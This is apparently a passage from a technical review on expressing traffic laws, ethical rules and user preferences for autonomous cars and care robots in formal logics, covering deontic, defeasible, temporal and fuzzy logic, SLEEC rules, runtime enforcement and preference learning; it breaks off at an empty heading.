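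The rule that right of way "is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. In a first version, each car ought either not to proceed or to have right of way from everyone else. If a car slides into a junction on a wet road, it can't avoid proceeding, which implies that it ought to make everybody else give way, though it has no power to do so. In the researchers' solution, the drivers as a group have a duty to give somebody right of way, and each car has a duty not to proceed without it.

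Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism is that RSS effectively allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for potential collisions between itself and others. But a car that brakes repeatedly can cause the driver behind to do the same, and a third car may then run into the second. They describe the RSS position as allowing a car to "refrain from refraining" from facilitating such an accident. In DAU, refraining from refraining from an act is equivalent to doing it.

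The equivalence is a theorem, but the translation of "facilitate" is open to doubt. The formula is true only if the car's action *guarantees* the accident. If the third driver might still brake in time, the car hasn't brought the accident about in DAU's sense, although most people would say that it contributed. The practical complaint holds without the theorem, because RSS, as the paper describes it, gives a car no duty concerning collisions between other cars.

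### Rules that give way to exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic combines duties with rules that can lose to other rules. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues use it for overtaking law in Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 says that a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. With shorter names, it becomes:

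r1: ⇒ [Forbidden] overtake

r2: clear_view, can_overtake_safely ⇒ [Permitted] overtake

r2 > r1

The first rule has no conditions, so overtaking is forbidden by default. If the driver has a clear view and can overtake safely, both rules apply and contradict each other. The third line gives r2 priority, so overtaking is permitted. Without that line, neither conclusion would follow.

The logic also has strict rules, which have no exceptions, such as "a motorbike is a vehicle", and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite one. Bhuiyan and colleagues give the example of "edge filtering", a manoeuvre that motorcyclists may perform. A defeater for riders without the right licence blocks the conclusion that they may do it, but doesn't establish that they may not. A law that clearly forbids it therefore has to be written as an ordinary rule with a higher priority.

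Rule 141, on overtaking to the left, became one ban and seven permissions that take priority over it. One of the permissions shows that a formal rule can differ from the law whichever logic is used. The law lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if this is safe. The published formal rule reuses a proposition from another exception and so requires that the driver can pass safely *in a marked lane*. On a road without marked lanes, the formal rule therefore forbids passing even when the law permits it.

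To test their approach, Bhuiyan and colleagues had drivers and experts judge 40 overtaking manoeuvres and compared the answers with those of a program based on the formal rules. Participants agreed with the program about legality 84% of the time on average in clear cases and 59% of the time in borderline ones. These figures measure agreement with people's opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that only the courts can interpret the rules authoritatively. The low agreement in borderline cases suggests that the logic handles exceptions well enough but leaves "safely" and "clear view" about as vague as before.

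### When temporal logic is enough

Engineers who prefer temporal logic have a reasonable reply to these arguments. They use a formula as a test. They don't assert that □ in_lane is true of every car, so a car that leaves its lane creates no contradiction. The formula is simply false for that run, which is what an inspector wants to know. Exceptions can go into the formula, and Rule 140 needs only one line:

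□(overtake → (clear_view ∧ can_overtake_safely))

A duty that arises from a breach can have its own formula, such as □(wrongly_out → ◇[≤2] in_lane) for the car in the opposite lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a human designer has to write such rules explicitly, but legislators usually write them explicitly too. For example, the law on damaged parked cars states what the driver must do next, so nobody has to derive that duty from values.

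The tools for temporal logic are also more mature. Esterle and colleagues used Spot, an existing program library, to turn their formulas into automata that monitor each rule. Defeasible and deontic logics also have reasoning programs, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an algorithm for checking whether a model has a particular duty under DAU. But LTL and MTL have much more tool support for checking a vehicle's full behaviour.

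Temporal logic is less suitable when a system must distinguish between more and less binding rules. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. A car sends the program its beliefs, its intentions and whether there is an emergency. The program returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it, and the car makes the final decision.

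These two labels don't cover permissions. Under Rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced and *may* also use fog lights. In the Prolog version, the car *should* switch its fog lights on, which turns a permission into a recommendation. A formula such as □(poor_visibility → fog_lights) would be worse, because it doesn't distinguish between a duty, a recommendation and a permission.

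Temporal logic with explicit exceptions is usually the better choice for testing whether a vehicle obeyed a particular rule. Deontic or defeasible logic is more useful for a program that has to explain which duties apply now, especially if the exceptions have their own exceptions. A team can use both, with a defeasible rule base to decide which duties apply and temporal formulas to test whether the vehicle fulfils them.

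### Standards of care

Some legal duties set a standard without describing any particular act. British law, for example, forbids driving without "reasonable consideration" for other road users. Collenette and colleagues cite being considerate as a legal requirement that will be difficult to implement. Adding logical operators wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in defining the proposition *considerate*.

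Engineers can formalise clear breaches. Splashing pedestrians is a familiar example of inconsiderate driving, so a team might require □((puddle ∧ pedestrian_close) → slow). Violating this without a good excuse is probably inconsiderate, but a car that satisfies it may still be inconsiderate in many other ways. Engineers can therefore use a list of such formulas to show a breach, but not to show that the car meets the standard.

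Engineers can also compare the car with human drivers. This works for outcomes that can be counted, such as collisions, but less well for conduct, because recorded traffic shows only what drivers usually do. If a quarter of human lane changes leave too little room, a car that does so equally often is typical, but the law may expect better. The Queensland experiment suggests that asking people to judge each manoeuvre helps mainly with the clear cases. For the others, engineers can choose a stricter limit than the law probably requires and record that the limit is their own.

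### Clauses from three current laws

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Part of this could become a probabilistic requirement, such as a maximum collision rate per million kilometres. The maximum is difficult to set because accident statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and nobody keeps separate figures for the careful and competent. Someone has to decide which drivers to leave out, and each exclusion makes the target stricter.

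The same Act counts a vehicle as travelling "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is close to a PCTL formula:

P≤p [F≤T infraction]

The Act gives no value for the probability p or the period T, but its wording rules out the simpler reading □ ¬infraction, because an acceptably low risk need not be zero. Requiring zero infractions would be stricter than this clause, and might make a car wait indefinitely behind a parked van rather than cross a solid line.

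UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. As Westhofen and colleagues quote the 2022 text, clause 5.1.2 requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules on the driving task in the country of operation. For Germany, the outer structure is easy to write:

□((active ∧ in_germany) → german_rules)

But *german_rules* stands for a whole traffic code, including the vague terms that Westhofen and colleagues couldn't fully define. The formula must also change whenever Germany amends its code, and a car that crosses a border needs a different formula. A manufacturer can therefore prove compliance only with a list of formalised rules as of a specific date, and needs other evidence for the rest.

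The EU's AI Act contains duties for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026. One of them, in Article 14, concerns human oversight. Among other things, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the home-care robot counts as high-risk, its developers might write:

□(stop_pressed → ◇[≤2 s] (halted ∧ safe_state))

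The Act sets no time limit, so the two seconds are the developers' choice. It also leaves them to work out what a safe state is for their robot. Freezing on the spot is probably safe if the robot is carrying a towel, but not if it is holding a pan of boiling water over the user's lap. In that case the robot may need more than two seconds to move the pan away and put it down.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The robot has no sensor for this state of mind. A formula could require the robot to display a warning before each task, but the user may stop reading it after a week. The developers would have to test the user as well as the robot to find out whether the user still notices the robot's mistakes.

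## Ethical and social requirements

Engineers can translate a legal requirement from the text of a statute, but for an ethical requirement they may have only a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy, and must write the text themselves. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Calinescu and colleagues, including Townsend, illustrate it with the home-care robot.

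### From principle to rule

Four steps lead to the rule about falls and assent from the start of the report:

1. Pick a principle, in this case human autonomy.
2. Choose something observable to stand in for it, which Calinescu and colleagues call a proxy. Here the proxy is that the user assents to a call for help.
3. Tie the proxy to a capability. The robot's voice recognition can supply a yes-or-no measure, *humanAssents*.
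4. Write the rule, with a lack of assent as the exception.

The group then looks for situations in which the rule conflicts with another principle and adds exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that Townsend and colleagues developed for nursing homes. A robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it should refuse and explain why. But if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them.

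The steps can change the robot's capabilities as well as the rules. The ALMI team added *humanAssents* to the list of capabilities only after considering ethical guidelines. Capabilities can also raise new ethical questions. For example, a camera that detects falls raises a question about privacy.

Calinescu and colleagues want ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users to take part. The group can draw its principles from governance frameworks, ethical theory, religious doctrines and local customs. According to Calinescu and colleagues, participants without technical training often propose requirements that nobody can build, while engineers overlook subtleties in what the others mean.

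Assent is much narrower than autonomy. The ALMI robot's user has a mild cognitive impairment and has just fallen, so a "no" may come from confusion or embarrassment. A carer who respected the user's autonomy would make sure the user understood the question, but the rule only requires the robot to get an answer. The robot would also comply if it kept asking until a tired user said yes. A model checker can't detect either problem, because the formal rule covers only assent. The people who write the rule should record the principle behind it, and test separately whether users understand what the robot is asking.

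### The SLEEC language

Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, define a small language for such rules. A specification starts with a list of events and measures, like the ALMI robot's. Each rule then has some of these parts:

- The *trigger* is an event that activates the rule. It can have a *guard*, which is a condition on the measures.
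- The *response* is an event that must happen, usually with a deadline ("within"), or one that must not happen for a stated period. A ban always needs a period, so that no rule can disable an action forever.
- An *otherwise* clause gives a fallback in case the deadline passes.
- An *unless* clause gives an exception, usually with a different response. If several exceptions apply, the last one (the "outermost") wins. If that one has no response, the rule imposes nothing.

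One example is a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts, to warn people that it is filming. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to someone is antisocial. A final exception removes both requirements above 35 °C. At 40 °C, for example, the drone may film freely even if a person is nearby, since there is probably a fire.

Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the ALMI robot. The first is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The table splits each rule into its parts.

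| | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal reminder | MealTime | InformUser, within 10 minutes | if userOccupied is true, RemindLater |
| Smoke alarm | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport, within 2 minutes | none |
| Fall | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport, within 4 minutes | if humanAssents is false, a 4-minute ban on CallEmergencySupport |

The meal rule has a gap because *RemindLater* has no deadline and nothing requires a second reminder to follow it. If the user is on the phone at noon, the robot can comply without ever mentioning lunch.

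The fall rule is easier to understand from two traces.

| Minute | Trace 1: the user assents | Trace 2: the user does not assent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | HumanOnFloor | HumanOnFloor |
| 3 | CallEmergencySupport | – |
| 5 | – | CallEmergencySupport |

Both traces satisfy the rule, because the call comes within four minutes in trace 1 and after the four-minute ban ends in trace 2. If the two robots swapped their timing, both would violate the rule, one by calling a minute late and the other by calling during the ban. A robot that never calls after a refusal also complies. So once the ban ends, the rule leaves the robot free to call or not, even if the user still objects.

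The traces assume that assent is known at minute 0. So does Yaman and colleagues' formal definition, in which a rule's measures are evaluated as soon as the trigger occurs. But a real robot has to ask, and *humanAssents* needs some value until the user answers. If that value is "false", the ban starts at once, and a user who says "yes" after 20 seconds still has to wait. If it is "true", the duty to call starts at once, and a later "no" doesn't cancel it. One remedy would be to make the user's answer the trigger and add a separate rule requiring the robot to ask promptly.

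### Four formal meanings

Researchers have proposed several mathematical meanings for SLEEC rules. Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which describes a system by the sequences of events it can take part in. The event *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The fall rule becomes a process that waits for *HumanOnFloor*, reads *humanAssents* and, if the user assents, allows at most four tocks before *CallEmergencySupport*.

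A model checker can compare a system's design with a process that represents its ethical and social rules. One drone, for example, must not fly home within five minutes of sounding its alarm, because its operators may be standing there. The model checker found a run that breaks this rule, in which the drone starts filming near a person, sounds the alarm a second later, detects that its battery is critical and flies home. The same method can find two rules that no system could always obey together, or a rule that another makes redundant.

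Those checks compare two rules at a time. Calinescu and colleagues also describe how to translate the whole rule set into an extended first-order logic. A satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of formulas is true, can then analyse the rules together. Users also list the harms that the rules must prevent and the functions that must remain possible. The checker can detect when the rules forbid one of these functions or fail to prevent one of these harms.

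Troquard and colleagues use plain propositional logic, which has no clock. The curtain rule becomes:

(asked ∧ dressed → open) ∧ (asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → refuse ∧ explain) ∧ (asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open)

Given the current facts, an ordinary logic solver works out what the robot must do. For example, if the user has asked, is undressed and isn't highly distressed, the robot must refuse and explain. Every known algorithm for this takes exponential time in the worst case, but Yaman and colleagues expect a system to have at most tens of rules. Because *open* and *refuse* are separate propositions, the solver finds no contradiction if one rule requires *open* and another requires *refuse*, unless the engineers add ¬(open ∧ refuse).

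The two groups also define "unless" differently. For Troquard and colleagues, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. Suppose the firefighting drone starts its camera at 40 °C with nobody nearby. Under Yaman and colleagues' definition, the temperature exception applies and the drone has no duty. Under Troquard and colleagues' definition, the first exception doesn't apply, so the temperature doesn't matter and the drone must sound its alarm. Both readings of the English are defensible, but a rule copied from one tool to another can change its meaning without anyone noticing.

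*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) argues that true-or-false logic is too crude for terms such as "undressed" and "highly distressed". It replaces "unless" with if-then-else and uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The user gives each kind of garment a score. If a T-shirt scores 0.4, trousers score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, someone wearing both counts as dressed, while someone wearing only socks and a hat does not.

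For distress, the robot sorts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into overlapping categories. Each combination of categories has a rule that assigns low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The final score is the average of these values D, with each rule weighted by how well it fits the measurements:

distress = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the only worked case, the distress score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because high distress dominates above it in their diagram. But 0.635 is slightly closer to the medium value than to the high one, and a threshold halfway between them, at 0.65, would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic makes the boundary explicit and adjustable but, like STL, leaves the choice of threshold to people. The score is also a proxy, since exercise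 can raise heart rate without distress. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with a robot or with users.

| Meaning | Includes time | What engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| timed process algebra | yes | whether two rules conflict or overlap, and whether a design complies |
| first-order logic | yes | whether the whole set prevents listed harms and permits listed functions |
| propositional logic | no | what the robot must do, given the current facts |
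| fuzzy logic | no | whether a matter of degree passes a threshold |

A team could sensibly use the first two while designing the robot and the third inside the robot itself, provided the team chooses one interpretation of "unless".

### Ranking concerns instead of writing rules

SLEEC rules state what to do in situations that somebody has foreseen. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) summarises a different approach, which Dennis and colleagues took in 2016. The agent program has an ethical policy that ranks concerns such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" by seriousness. Other software labels each available plan with the concerns it would violate, and the agent picks the least unethical plan.

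The property to verify is that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every available alternative violates one at least as serious. Let V(p) be the set of concerns that, according to the agent's beliefs, plan p would violate, and let s(c) be the seriousness of concern c. If the agent chooses p, then:

for every c in V(p) and every available plan q, there is some d in V(q) with s(d) ≥ s(c)

A plan that violates nothing always satisfies this property, and when such a plan is available, only plans that violate nothing satisfy it. Since the lists of plans and concerns are finite, engineers can write the property out in the belief language described earlier and have a program model checker try every combination.

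Suppose an unmanned aircraft has lost engine power and can glide to any one of three places. Its policy rates the seriousness of harm to people as 3, damage to property as 2, and a breach of airspace rules as 1.

| Where it comes down | Concerns violated | Highest seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| a busy park | harm to people | 3 |
| a car park with nobody in it | damage to property | 2 |
| an empty field across a no-fly boundary | breach of airspace rules | 1 |

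The aircraft must choose the field, because the car park and the park both involve more serious violations. Choosing the car park would mean damaging property, and the field involves no violation that serious. If the aircraft is too low to reach the field, the car park becomes the right choice, because the park is worse.

The property does not account for the number of people at risk or the probability of harm. If the aircraft can reach only two parks, with one person in the first and fifty in the second, the property allows it to land in either. A small chance of hitting a walker in the field must be treated either as harm to people or as no harm. Like other proofs about an agent's beliefs, a proof of this property does not cover perception, so the agent still satisfies the property if it lands on a family that its camera missed.

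A ranking covers combinations of dangers that no rule mentions, but it applies the same order everywhere. The ALMI rules don't seem to follow a single order. After a fall, the user's refusal outweighs the risk to their health, but when the smoke alarm sounds, the robot doesn't consult the user. The developers could explain this by ranking danger to the neighbours above autonomy and danger to the user below it. With enough such distinctions, the ranking would become about as detailed as a list of rules.

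### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, described a program that enforces SLEEC rules on a working robot. In their scenario, a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and eat properly in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules, including this one for training sessions:

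- If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
- unless they have already had encouragement, in which case ask them how to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The enforcer reads the robot's sensor data, evaluates the rules and sends any resulting duties to the robot's task scheduler, which gives them priority over the tasks it had planned. Engineers can load a new set of rules without stopping the robot or changing its main program.

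| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 750 random situations, nine rules | the expected duty every time |
| delay between a change in the situation and the robot's instruction | 76 ms on average, 104 ms at most |
| rule set about the size of a published 39-rule driving example | about 15 ms to evaluate the rules |
| 110 artificial rule sets, 5,500 situations | evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses |

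The delays seem small enough for reminders and calls to a nurse. The test program simulated the robot's perception, and the expected answers came from the same definition of SLEEC rules that the enforcer implements. The perfect score therefore shows that the enforcer executes the rules faithfully, but not that the rules are right.

For the training rule, the enforcer uses Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless", so the exception for physical problems applies only if the patient also did too few repetitions and has already had encouragement. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels pain gets the next exercise a minute later. Under Yaman and colleagues' reading, the robot would alert a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say that severe problems belong in the robot's main program. That choice is defensible if somebody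 does put them there, but all 750 tests would give the same results whether or not anyone did.

The team also tried the training rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which responded correctly, though the prototype doesn't yet implement time limits. Four academics who publish on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules, and their comments led to changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. Patients and nurses might have raised different points.

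### Objections and replies

One objection is that principles don't determine rules. Charisi and colleagues point out that ethical guidelines are usually very abstract, and that a machine can implement at most one restricted interpretation of them. Respect for autonomy could justify "call unless the user refuses" or "call only if the user agrees", and the two differ when the user doesn't answer. Defenders can reply that the process is meant to make people choose and to record their choice so that others can criticise it. Calinescu and colleagues also propose more sector-specific guidance and shared collections of requirements, so that each team doesn't have to start from a phrase such as "human dignity".

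No list of exceptions is complete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer treats a situation as ethically acceptable if no rule applies to it, which they acknowledge is correct only if the rules are complete. The usual remedy is to let people add exceptions later, even while the robot is running, but this doesn't help when a mistake goes unnoticed or is fatal. Those mistakes have to be anticipated during elicitation, which stops when the participants have no new concerns, so its coverage depends on who takes part. Calinescu and colleagues accept that there is no settled test for when a rule set is "sufficient".

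Another objection is that obeying rules isn't moral judgement. Charisi and colleagues note that philosophers are still debating whether a machine can be a moral agent. They mention a problem called "Cake or Death", in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to people, but a machine has the background knowledge only if somebody supplies it. Similarly, a robot that follows the fall rule has no information about why assent matters, so it can't recognise a case in which the rule defeats its own purpose.

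Charisi and colleagues' account suggests that the motivation for ethical behaviour comes from the designers, users and regulators, who need evidence about what the machine does. This seems sufficient for a robot with a few well-understood tasks. Calinescu and colleagues overstate their case when they call their approach "the only way" to ensure that an agent acts as a human who follows the norms would, because Charisi and colleagues describe systems that learn ethical preferences from examples. A better argument for explicit rules is that engineers can check them before the robot goes into use.

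Finally, the people involved may disagree about a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third thought it only met a legal requirement, and the researchers sided with the third. That dispute affected only how the rule was labelled, but a dispute about the fall rule would change what happens to someone who has fallen.

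Calinescu and colleagues reply that if the participants can't agree on the rules, the developers should cancel the project. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents the use of a robot that could violate people's norms and may show regulators where there are gaps. This is a more serious answer than letting the developer pick a side. But it requires somebody with the authority to stop a product and a way to decide when discussion has failed, which Calinescu and colleagues list as an open problem. Cancelling also leaves some users worse off than they would have been with an imperfect robot. Some disagreements don't require a single answer, because two households can have robots with different rules about assent, as long as both rules are safe and lawful.

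## User preferences

Households can also differ on matters of preference rather than principle. One user wants the lunch reminder exactly on time, while another would rather finish the crossword first. Both timings are safe and lawful.

A formula such as □(meal_time → ◇[≤10 min] told) is true whether the reminder comes after one minute or after nine, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. A preference compares behaviours that are both acceptable. Preferences vary between people, and one person's may change from day to day. Going against a preference makes a behaviour less desirable but still acceptable. To account for preferences, engineers need a formula that defines the acceptable runs and an ordering of those runs.

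### Weights

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) extends STL with positive weights. Engineers can attach them to parts of a formula and to moments in a time interval, for instance to reward a robot for finishing early. The weights change the robustness score (the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula), but not whether the formula is true.

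Suppose a user has four wishes about the laundry, and the robot has two possible plans.

| Wish | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise during the afternoon nap | 5 | breaks it | keeps it |
| laundry finished by four | 2 | keeps it | breaks it |
| robot out of the living room during the news | 2 | keeps it | breaks it |
| robot back on its dock by seven | 2 | keeps it | breaks it |
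| Total weight of broken wishes | | 5 | 6 |

A weighted sum chooses plan A. A strict ranking with the nap first chooses plan B, because only plan A breaks the top wish.

Adding the weights is defensible if the user would give up a quiet nap to avoid the other three annoyances together. The weights then have to be fairly accurate, since plan B would win if the smaller ones were 1.6 instead of 2. Ranking the preferences is defensible if no number of small annoyances would be as bad as a lost nap, or if the user gave only an order and somebody else made up the numbers. But under a ranking, a plan that protects the nap would win even if it went against thirty small wishes.

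Weighted STL can favor either plan, because Mehdipour and colleagues define two versions of the score. One version counts only the worst weighted breach, and the other adds up all the weighted breaches. Both scale the weights to sum to 1. If every breach has size 1, plan A scores −5/11 in both versions, while plan B scores −2/11 in the first and −6/11 in the second. A higher score is better, so plan B ranks higher in the first version and plan A in the second. A team therefore has to specify the version as well as the weights.

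In Mehdipour and colleagues' driving example, a car must reach its goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, but no route does all three. One route crosses the blocked area at two of the eight time points, and another leaves the lane at two. The routes tie when the requirements have equal weights, and a higher weight on avoiding the blocked area makes leaving the lane the better choice. Both routes have negative scores because both violate the formula. A negative score alone doesn't distinguish a violated preference from a violated safety rule, so engineers should put the safety rules in a separate formula that every plan must satisfy.

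### Rankings

Weights are hard to set. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes them as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret. With a ranking, users only have to put the rules in order. Planners have used ranked LTL rules since at least 2013 (*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*).

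*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) describes a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home by juggling and making balloon animals. The robot must keep visiting both common rooms, and it has a ranked list of wishes. One is that if it makes balloon animals in room 1, it should do the same in room 2. But the residents of room 2 might prefer not to see the balloon act.

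The planner turns the ranking into penalties. With n wishes, the penalty for breaking the wish in position i is n^(n−i). For the four laundry wishes, the penalties are 64, 16, 4 and 1, so plan A's total is 64 and plan B's is 21. The penalty for breaking any wish is larger than the combined penalty for breaking all the wishes below it, so ordering plans by total penalty always matches the ranking.

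This works because each wish is either kept or broken. Halder and colleagues point out that if the size of a breach also matters, there is generally no set of weights that reproduces a ranking. A strict ranking is also awkward here, because half a second of noise during the nap would count for more than laundry that is a day late. Halder and colleagues' planner groups breaches into bands by size and encodes the results as one number, with the most important wish in the leading binary digits. If two plans' breaches of a wish fall in the same band, the plans tie on that wish and the next most important wish decides between them.

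Engineers can also write a ranking into the formula itself. The language in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) has an operator that means "this if possible, otherwise that". It would suit a user who wants a spoken reminder, or a text message if speaking isn't possible.

Preferences can sometimes be partly met, which requires choosing how to compare degrees of satisfaction. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) compares a system that always meets one of two preferences and neglects the other with a system that meets both repeatedly, but not always. Either system can rank higher, depending on the order in which the planner compares the degrees of satisfaction.

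### Outcomes that people can't rank

People can't always say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) gives two reasons: people may have to decide with limited time and information, and some outcomes have no common basis for comparison. A partial order allows for this by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked.

In their example, a robot bee pollinates the garden of a man called Bob. The best outcome is tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower, which they write in LTLf as:

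(¬daisies ∧ ¬orchids) U (tulips ∧ ○◇(daisies ∨ orchids))

Bob can't rank the two middle outcomes. The battery is small and the weather is uncertain, so the planner has to compare probabilities. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| best: tulips first, then another kind | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| middle: two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids | 0 | 0.3 |
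| middle: only tulips | 0 | 0.3 |
| worst: only daisies, only orchids or nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Rahmani and colleagues describe three ways to compare such policies:

- The "weak" order compares, for each outcome, the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. X has the higher probability for the best outcome (0.5 against 0.2), and the two policies tie on the others, so X wins.
- The "weak\*" order compares, for each outcome, the probability of avoiding both that outcome and anything worse. Y avoids the worst outcome with probability 0.8, X does so with probability 0.5, and they tie on the others, so Y wins.
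- The "strong" order includes both kinds of comparison, so neither policy wins.

Bob ranks the outcomes the same way in all three cases. Someone also has to find out how much he minds a bad day in the garden.

### Obtaining preferences

The simplest way to learn users' preferences is to ask them. The home-care robot's meal rule, for example, came from discussions with stakeholders. People can easily express a wish like the rule's exception for a busy user, but few could give it a weight, so researchers also infer weights from people's choices.

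#### Comparing pairs of behaviours

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight participants aged 25 to 35. In one scenario, a car approached a stop sign, and in the other, it approached a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario, the researchers simulated 100 runs that obeyed the traffic rule. They showed each participant 50 pairs of runs and asked which run they preferred.

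The traffic rule is a weighted STL formula whose weights are unknown. The program tries 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the one that gives the preferred run the higher score in the most pairs. It learned from 35 pairs and predicted the preferred run in the other 15. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits and compared the results with those of two standard learning methods, which use the formula's unweighted score as only one of several inputs.

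| Method | Correct, stop sign | Correct, pedestrian | Chose the lawful run over the unlawful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 100 pairs, using one participant's answers about the stop sign. The training data contained only lawful runs. When the researchers added 50 pairs with an unlawful run to the training data, the other two methods improved to 87% and 100%, but neither guarantees the right choice for a new pair.

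Weighted STL always ranks a run that obeys the rule above one that breaks it, because all the weights are positive. A run that obeys the rule has a positive score, a run that breaks it has a negative score, and multiplying by positive weights can't change the sign. If a participant prefers a run that breaks the rule to one that obeys it, no weights fit that answer, so the program fits as many of the other answers as it can. The safety rule is in the formula, and the program learns only how to rank the runs that obey it. If every available run breaks the rule, the weights still rank them, although nobody compared such runs during training.

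The differences in accuracy are small for a sample of eight people, so the main advantage is the guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only what is written in the formula, so a lawful stop that frightens a cyclist still gets a positive score.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replaced the random search with an exact optimisation method. In a simulated navigation task with five pairs, reversing one answer changed the robot's path. They also used Formula 1 results from three years at Monza to predict the order of the cars in 2025. With retired cars excluded, the new method fitted 92.9% of the training pairs, compared with an average of 86.7% for random search, but the two methods did about equally well on the 2025 race (81.7% and 82.5%). With retired cars included, a formula that left out lap times fitted 90.2%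 of the training pairs but only 64.7% of the test pairs. A better fit to past answers is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned what somebody wants.

The 2025 paper treats a learned weight as a measure of importance, which can be misleading. Suppose a robot satisfies a distance rule with a margin of 0.4 and a noise rule with a margin of 0.6, both suitably scaled. The score is the smaller margin, which is 0.4 for distance. Tripling the weight on distance raises that margin to 1.2, so the score becomes the noise margin of 0.6. A larger weight on distance thus makes distance matter less for runs that satisfy both rules. Mehdipour and colleagues' version avoids this by using one minus the scaled weight when a run satisfies a rule.

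Both methods need an expert to write the formula first. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents a method that learns both the goals and the partial order over them. Shown two runs, people can answer that they prefer one, are indifferent, or can't compare them. The method produces an automaton that sorts runs into ranks. Deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

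#### Learning from demonstrations

A user can also show the robot what to do. Karagulle and colleagues cite work by Chou and colleagues on learning LTL task specifications from demonstrations. But a formula that every run satisfies fits any set of good demonstrations, so a learner needs a criterion that favors stricter formulas.

A similar problem affects weights. The 2025 paper proposes choosing the weights that give the demonstrated runs the highest total score, but it doesn't test this. If all the demonstrations obey the rules, setting every weight to its maximum gives the highest total, and the program learns nothing about the user. The method would therefore depend heavily on the optional penalty on large weights that Karagulle and colleagues mention.

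### How much the answers show

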